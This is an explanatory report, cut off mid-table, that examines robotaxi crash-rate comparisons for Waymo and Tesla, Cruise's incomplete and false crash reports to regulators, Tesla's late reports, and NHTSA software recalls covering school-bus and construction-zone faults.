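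Human drivers also report fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone are not reported to police, while robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes. Researchers can correct for this by raising the human figure, so that 68 injury crashes in police records become 100, or by leaving out robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

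The human and automated driving being compared must also involve similar roads and hours. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's comparisons leave them out because its driverless cars have driven few miles on them. Crash rates also differ between neighborhoods and between day and night, so a fleet that works downtown on Saturday nights should be compared with people driving on similar streets at similar times.

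### Waymo's own studies

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It is Waymo's own research, and the company announced in July, in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted it. The study covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from state records for 2023. They used traffic data to estimate how many miles people drive at each time of day.

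Waymo's data page has newer figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and add Atlanta. Waymo produced them with the methods of its earlier peer-reviewed studies. In the table, the ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have shifted the result. The crash numbers are calculated from the page's percentages.

| Outcome | To September 2025, adjusted for place and time | To June 2026, adjusted for place | Crashes to June 2026 |
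|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower (77–88) | 82% lower | About 183, against 1,024 expected from human drivers |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower (80–93) | 82% lower | About 80, against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 90% lower (78–100) | 95% lower | About 3, against 58 |

Waymo has driven enough miles for all three differences to be statistically significant. The last difference is based on about three crashes, so the true reduction could be between roughly 85 and 99 percent. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and some reports may arrive late. Three more confirmed cases would still leave a 90 percent reduction.

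Some of the adjustments favor Waymo. Without the correction for injuries that people don't report, its latest injury rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, rather than 82 percent lower. The adjustment for time of day also favors Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average. Waymo does a larger share of its driving at risky hours and in crowded districts, and human drivers with the same pattern would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as average.

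That is the right benchmark for judging what happens when a robotaxi replaces someone driving at 2 a.m., but it is a lenient test of how well the software drives, because some of those drivers are drunk or exhausted. Even without the largest of these adjustments, Waymo's injury rate would be about 69 percent lower.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. It had 86 and 90 percent fewer than people driving newer cars, so little of its advantage comes from having newer vehicles. The data differ from those in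 the crash studies, but Waymo helped produce this study too.

### What independent researchers found

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known brand name. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard, even with every "maybe" counted as a yes.

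Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on only two crashes.

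In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's page gives a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76 percent. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and theirs is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo did add them, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

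Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but the fivefold gap between it and the IIHS benchmark is concerning. Waymo still does better than human drivers on the IIHS benchmark. Its published injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 47 percent below the IIHS figure for humans, even though Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that the police may not know about.

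Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

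Waymo's cars also drive many miles without a passenger, 48 percent of their California total in the third quarter of 2026. If that share held everywhere, an injury rate 82 percent lower per mile would be about 65 percent lower per mile with a passenger.

The IIHS study is not completely independent of Waymo. It used its own counts and benchmark, but it took the mileage from Waymo, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that one ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one.

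Jang's method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall. It also relies on a language model to classify the crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this discrepancy to the way companies describe their own crashes in the narratives.

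Being safer than the average driver is a modest standard, even if the comparison is perfect. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this objection, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Britain plans to use a more demanding standard, the careful and competent driver, but it is harder to measure against. Nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

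### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a long record without one is weak evidence of safety. If deaths happen at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, a researcher can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

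American drivers have had between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the lower figure, the calculation is:

3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100 million) = about 273 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They arrived at 275 million miles, assuming that the fleet has no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The 30 million miles mentioned earlier, in connection with disengagements, is a looser estimate. It assumes a higher human death rate and is only the distance in which human drivers would have one fatal accident on average.

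Waymo has now driven almost exactly the RAND distance, but that distance is based on the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On city streets in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's first 50 million miles would have included 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would also have had none 33 percent of the time.

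By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes had risen to about six. On this rough benchmark, Waymo could show that it was safer only if it had been in at most one fatal crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's page includes deaths in the serious-injury category and does not list them separately. The company says there that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

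The same arithmetic helps interpret Waymo's city figures. The company's page reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three places, but the evidence is much stronger in one of them than in the other two.

| Area | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of having none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 3% |
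| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is convincing on its own, while the one from Atlanta could easily be luck.

### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has made similar claims with much weaker evidence. After it launched robotaxis in Austin, its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Those figures come from customers' cars, where a human has to supervise FSD. They measure the software and its driver together, so they can't show how safe a Tesla is without a driver.

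In June 2026 the senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation from May, describes how Tesla compared crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. The federal figures include many milder crashes.

If two groups of cars drive equally far, each could have 50 tow-away crashes, with airbags deploying in 20 of them. Comparing the first group's 20 airbag crashes with the second group's 50 tow-away crashes would make the first group look 60 percent safer, although their records are identical. The senators note that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes.

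They also object that Tesla compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. The age difference would probably explain only a small part of an 85 percent reduction, because the two sets of results in the Swiss Re study imply that drivers of newer cars had 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers overall.

Another criticism is that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers toward a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. But a longer window also includes some crashes that the driver caused after switching the system off. Tesla's telematics may also miss some of the worst crashes.

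Any driver-assistance system is also hard to compare with human drivers because owners choose when to switch it on. If they use it mostly on easy roads, its miles will be safer than average even if the software makes no difference. Owners may also take over just before the hard parts of a drive.

The airbag mismatch seems the most serious of these problems, because it could make FSD look much safer than ordinary driving even if it were no safer. Tesla's figures probably exaggerate FSD's safety, though that doesn't mean FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Outsiders can't tell how large the exaggeration is without the underlying data.

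Without mileage, outsiders can calculate even less about Tesla's robotaxis. They can only work out how far the cars would need to have driven for a given number of crashes to match the human rate. Ten crashes serious enough to report to the police, for example, would match the IIHS rate for human drivers if the cars had driven about 2.5 million miles, and would exceed it if they had driven less.

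Even this requires deciding which crashes are serious enough. The senators complain that Tesla routinely redacts the details, and say it is the only company that does. But Teoh and colleagues found some redacted information in nearly all the robotaxi narratives they read, so the problem is not limited to Tesla.

### Why outsiders can check Waymo's figures

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage for each area, the federal report number of every crash it counted, and the data behind its human benchmark. A critic who disagrees with one of Waymo's choices can therefore change it and recalculate the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they had no such data for Cruise.

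Waymo publishes all this voluntarily and decides how to present it. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it narrowed its web page in June 2025 to injuries and airbag deployments, which it considers more relevant to safety. That choice is defensible, and the figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. But Waymo could also stop publishing its mileage without breaking federal rules.

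Voluntary publication also creates a bias. A company with a good record has more reason to publish it, so Waymo's results are poor evidence about companies that don't publish theirs. Teoh and colleagues want standardized monthly reports of mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. The two senators also want NHTSA to make companies report mileage and disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. Mileage alone would let researchers start checking every robotaxi company as they now check Waymo.

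### What an average hides

Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. Its page shows 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers have and 93 percent fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The other vehicle probably hit the Waymo in most of them, since it did so in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample.

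A system can also do well in most conditions and badly in one. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. An overall crash rate would not have shown this. The study mixed Level 2 cars with more automated ones, so the dawn and dusk figure may not apply to today's robotaxis.

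Waymo's average over 271 million miles also combines every software version since its driverless service began. Suppose an update doubled the injury rate for two weeks before the company replaced it. In California, where Waymo drives about 2.6 million miles a week, that would mean about seven injury crashes in those two weeks instead of three or four. Chance alone could produce that many, and the long-run average would hardly change.

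Crash reports are least informative about rare situations. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers would have 300 injury crashes on ordinary streets and one in construction zones, while a robotaxi fleet has 50 and three. The fleet's total is 82 percent lower, but it has three times as many crashes in construction zones. Three crashes are too few to establish that the fleet is more dangerous there, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or more about 8 percent of the time. However, an engineer who read the three reports might find the same software fault in all of them.

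A fault that recurs without causing a crash, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction lanes, does not affect the crash rate.

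## What happened when companies reported late, incompletely or falsely?

Crash statistics depend on companies' reports, some of which have been incomplete or late. In October 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left the most damaging part of a crash out of its reports to NHTSA. It paid about $2.1 million in fines, lost its driverless permits in California and later admitted to a criminal charge. Tesla reported many crashes months late and blamed a fault in its data collection. NHTSA began auditing those delays in August 2025 and does not appear to have fined the company.

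### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

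Exponent, an engineering firm, analyzed the crash for a report that Cruise (2024) later made public. The car's software lost track of the woman as she fell and misclassified the crash as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't register this because of a map error. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software never detected that a person was underneath. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

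The Nissan driver was therefore mainly to blame for the first part of the crash, which Cruise told regulators about, but a fault in Cruise's software caused the dragging.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

The same report reconstructs the next day in detail.

| Time on October 3 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts that the car may have moved with the woman underneath, in a chat channel with 77 employees |
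| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 employees attend a meeting that covers the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to update the company's press statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the California DMV without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the car's full 45-second video, which shows it |
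| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a crash report with NHTSA that omits it |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco officials watch the full video and ask about the car's second movement, which Cruise confirms |

Cruise's staff understood how important the dragging was. In notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the video and wait for questions, but the presenter's home internet kept failing. Two people also recalled that he paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Afterwards another lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the full version, but nobody called the agency to explain.

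Cruise's written reports also left out the dragging at first, even though their narratives must cover what happens after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and his supervisors, who did know, approved it without adding it. A week later he filed an update stating that there was nothing new, and no lawyer reviewed it. Cruise added the dragging on November 3, after General Motors urged it to.

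Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of the video the department saw. The DMV says it ended at the car's first stop, while most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full version playing, with interruptions. A search of the presenter's computer didn't settle the question. Nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged someone. Two employees recalled hearing secondhand that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the officials hadn't noticed it.

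An employee also called the California Public Utilities Commission that day and left out the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, but the official he spoke to says he didn't. The commission received the video on October 19, after formally requesting it.

Cruise misled the press more plainly. Overnight, before its communications staff knew otherwise, it told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. It kept giving out that statement into the afternoon, hours after its leaders learned it was false. The video it showed journalists left out the dragging.

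### How the omission came out

The city officials who saw the full video on October 3 had Cruise replay it several times. On October 6 Forbes published the first public report of the dragging, citing Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. NHTSA noticed the second movement when it watched the video, and it opened a defect investigation on October 16. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

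So the evidence that Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging came from Cruise itself. Cruise probably did not plan to hide the dragging from every regulator, since it would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video if it had. But a regulator that receives only a written account can miss a lot. The video and the crash report reached NHTSA within an hour of each other, and only the video showed the dragging.

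### Was it deceit?

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Cruise paid for the work (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview any regulators.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Early news stories had wrongly said the Cruise car caused the first collision, and executives were so intent on correcting them that they neglected the rest of the crash. The firm criticized the company for assuming that regulators would understand the video without explanation. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

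Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what each employee was thinking. But it is a reason to doubt the more lenient conclusion of a law firm working for the company.

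### What Cruise lost

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision |
| December 14, 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24 percent of its staff |
| June 20, 2024 | The utilities commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA announces a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
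| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 10, 2024 | General Motors announces that it will stop funding the robotaxi business |

The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had waited for the full facts. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a commission judge asked why it shouldn't pay the full $112,500. SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times the three fines combined. Cruise's permit to carry passengers remained suspended after the penalty, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

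NHTSA's consent order also put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years. The company had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet with the agency every quarter, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press. The order covered two reports on the October crash and several other incomplete ones, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. By then the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had fired nine other executives.

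In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors agreed to suspend the criminal case against Cruise for three years while the company met their conditions. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year.

### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's case concerns whether it reported crashes on time and whether it reported all of them. NHTSA (2025) opened audit query AQ25002 in August 2025 after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It filed many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault.

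In September NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that listed 123 suspect reports. NHTSA asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, since the reporting deadline runs from that notice. Suppose a car sends in a crash record in March, Tesla's software fails to flag it, and an employee finds it in September. If notice means that the data reached Tesla, a report filed that week is about six months late. If it means that an employee knew about the crash, the report may be on time. The first reading seems better, because under the second a company would get more time to report if its software failed to flag crashes.

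NHTSA also had preliminary information that communication parts in some cars had not been working properly. In those cases the data may not have reached Tesla, which would strengthen the company's argument about notice.

NHTSA suspected that some crashes were still missing. It had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported, and it asked Tesla for a list of any such crashes. In a revised letter on October 10, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that the company's own data don't support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had learned about from a newspaper article.

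Tesla began to answer on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could learn from them and that others might use them to smear the brand. Electrek (2026) reported that in January 2026 Tesla asked for more time in a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, complaining that answering several NHTSA inquiries at once was "unduly burdensome". It still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could get through about 300 a day. NHTSA gave it five more weeks.

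As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the audit or announced a penalty. Tesla's explanation is plausible, since a company that repaired a broken data system would find a batch of old crashes to report. But because the answers are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the fault explains all 123 reports or how long Tesla took to notice it.

### Why regulators need a second source

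In both cases the company held the original records and gave the regulator a summary. A regulator that sees only the summary can check it for blanks and contradictions, but needs another source to find out what the company left out.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Video | What the vehicle did | The company may have the only copy |
| Police and firefighters | That a crash happened, and the state of the scene | They often can't tell whether the automated system was on |
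| Hospitals | How badly someone was hurt | Their records may not identify the vehicle |
| Lawsuits | Internal messages and vehicle data | They can take years, and many end in private settlements |
| Whistleblowers | What employees knew | Someone has to risk their career |

Bystanders' footage could have exposed the dragging even without Cruise's help, because the crash happened at a busy downtown intersection. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing video from before the impact with pictures of where it ended up. Sometimes the company has the video instead. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal collision in which Tesla held both the video and data showing that driver assistance was on.

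Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a company has failed to produce. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019, her family's lawyers hired an expert who recovered the car's crash data, which Tesla had said it could not find. In August 2025, more than six years after the crash and too late to serve as a warning, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that span many incidents. In 2023 Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla technician, gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt internal files that included thousands of customer complaints about unexpected acceleration and braking.

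Checking a driver's account against a second source can also clear a company. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

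### Do the penalties deter bad reporting?

Fines alone probably don't deter companies from reporting late, incompletely or falsely. When General Motors closed Cruise, its robotaxi business, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. Cruise's three fines totaled $2.1 million, less than one day of those savings.

NHTSA's fines are small because the law caps them per violation per day. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 24. At the 2025 maximum of $27,874 per day for each violation, the fine for those 55 days would be about $1.5 million. Cruise paid roughly that amount, although its penalty also covered other reports.

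A company with many late reports faces a larger fine, up to the cap of about $139 million. If all 123 of the suspect Tesla reports were late, the fine would reach the cap after 41 days, and further delay would not increase it. Tesla takes in more than $90 billion a year, so the maximum fine equals a little over half a day's revenue.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It could no longer run its driverless service in California, and it soon stopped driverless operations everywhere else. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016. That loss can't all be blamed on the bad report, because General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The DMV had suspended the permits partly because of how the car behaved, so Cruise might have lost them even if it had reported honestly.

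That last point weakens the deterrent. Suppose a company expects a three-month suspension if it reports a serious software fault honestly, and a 12-month suspension if it hides the fault and the regulator finds out. Hiding the fault leads to a longer expected suspension only if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent (3 ÷ 12). Regulators can make honesty the better choice by penalizing concealment much more heavily than the fault itself, or by making discovery more likely. Second sources make discovery more likely, so they are as important to deterrence as the size of the penalty.

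A suspension also works only against companies that need a permit. California requires none for Level 2 systems, so the DMV could not have suspended a permit over late reports about customers' Teslas. The federal fine is the main deterrent against late reports of that kind.

### Deceit, carelessness and broken data systems

A regulator can't tell from a crash report alone whether someone hid a missing fact, forgot it or never received it, but each case calls for a different remedy.

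Heavier penalties make most sense for deceit, especially if they fall on the people responsible. Cruise paid the criminal fine as a company, whereas under Britain's duty of candor managers can also be prosecuted. Regulators can also require the original video and vehicle data after any serious crash, which would make giving a false account riskier.

Cruise seems to have been mostly careless in its second report. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, including on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition, and the paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all. A review by someone who had seen the video probably would have corrected the misunderstanding, but a larger fine would not have. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash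 report.

Even careful staff can't report a crash if the data never reach them, so companies need to test their data systems regularly. A company could put 100 artificial crash records through its system every month. If only 80 reached the people who file reports, the company would know about the fault before many real records went missing. NHTSA asked Tesla for a history of outages that might have affected its reports, and the agency could require every company to disclose such outages when they happen.

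Penalties are harder to set for broken reporting systems than for deceit. If NHTSA fined Tesla heavily for every old crash it found and reported, other companies would have less reason to search their own records. If it never fined anyone for a broken reporting system, companies would have little reason to keep theirs working. A reasonable compromise would be a smaller fine for a company that finds the fault itself, discloses it promptly and lets the regulator check the original data.

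## Do recalls fix faulty driving software?

Recalls don't always fix faulty driving software. A company can install new software on every robotaxi it runs within about two weeks, but the new version may still make the same mistake. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, and they drove into closed freeway lanes a few months after a recall for entering construction zones. NHTSA also has doubts about Tesla's recall of Autopilot. A company that recalls its software has to tell NHTSA how many vehicles received the remedy, but it doesn't have to prove beforehand that the remedy works.

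### How a fault becomes a recall

Federal law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. A defect can be in a vehicle's performance as well as its parts, so bad driving by an automated driving system can qualify. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. That ruling is useful for driving software, because even the engineers who trained a neural network may not be able to explain why it made a particular mistake.

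NHTSA's investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they ask the company for records and look for a pattern. If they find one, they may open a more detailed engineering analysis, which can include tests. If they conclude that the vehicles are defective, they ask the company to recall them. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the company can fight the order in court.

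The agency rarely has to go that far, because companies file nearly all recalls themselves. A company that decides its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days or risk a fine. Waymo's safety board, for instance, decided on its construction-zone recall on June 8, 2026, and the company reported it on June 12. Companies often call these recalls voluntary, which means only that NHTSA did not order them. Filing also tends to be cheaper than fighting NHTSA in public, and a company can file without accepting the agency's view of the problem.

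In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who have to take their cars to a dealer. Roughly a quarter of recalled cars never get the repair. Software updates largely solve that problem. Tesla can update its customers' cars wirelessly, and Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no customers to notify.

After a recall, the company normally has to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy. This count is useful when owners are slow to have a dangerous airbag replaced, but a robotaxi company can apply the remedy to all its recalled vehicles before it files the first report.

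### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall covered just over two million cars, nearly every car it had sold with Autopilot in the United States. NHTSA had begun investigating in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot handled much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers watching the road. Tesla disagreed with this analysis but filed the recall to resolve the investigation.

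The update made Autopilot's warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. Cars with the new software were still crashing, and NHTSA soon counted 20 such crashes. Its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and those who look at their phones on the highway are probably less likely to choose closer supervision.

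Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on, so the 20 crashes don't show that the update achieved nothing. They were still a good reason to check whether it worked, but more than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's case is easier to follow because the software does all the driving and the company has described the fault in detail. On September 22, 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove past before the bus retracted its stop arm, the stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus. Waymo found this incident through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known instance of the fault.

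Waymo explained the cause in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This design did not cause the problem until a software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

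On October 30 Waymo decided to correct the fault outside its normal release schedule, and by November 17 it had updated every affected car. Its safety board met on December 2, considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and changed nothing on them, because the fix was already installed. But it put the fault, its cause and the date of the fix on the public record, so NHTSA could later check which incidents had happened after that date.

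Waymo found the first incident, but outsiders found many of the others. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for opening the investigation that October. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo going around a bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district then documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. At least some of Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm. A district without such cameras would have found it much harder to notice or prove the problem.

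The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On November 24, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so (Topka 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

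There were already signs that Waymo's updates might not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet quoted a letter in which the school district counted five violations after November 5, the day Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17. But the old software can't explain the December 1 violation reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

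On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the fix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006. The agency found that a majority of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after November 17, 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

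Without the total, "a majority" is hard to interpret, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. With invented incident counts, the comparison might look like this:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents per week | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The weekly rate of these incidents fell by about 60 percent after the update, so it may have helped a good deal. But 60 percent of all the incidents happened after the update, which Waymo had said corrected the defect.

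Waymo responded to the query by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, a later change may have succeeded where the November update did not. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, and the months since March include the summer vacation.

### Construction zones

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The first four rows of the table come from Waymo's recall filings.

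| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
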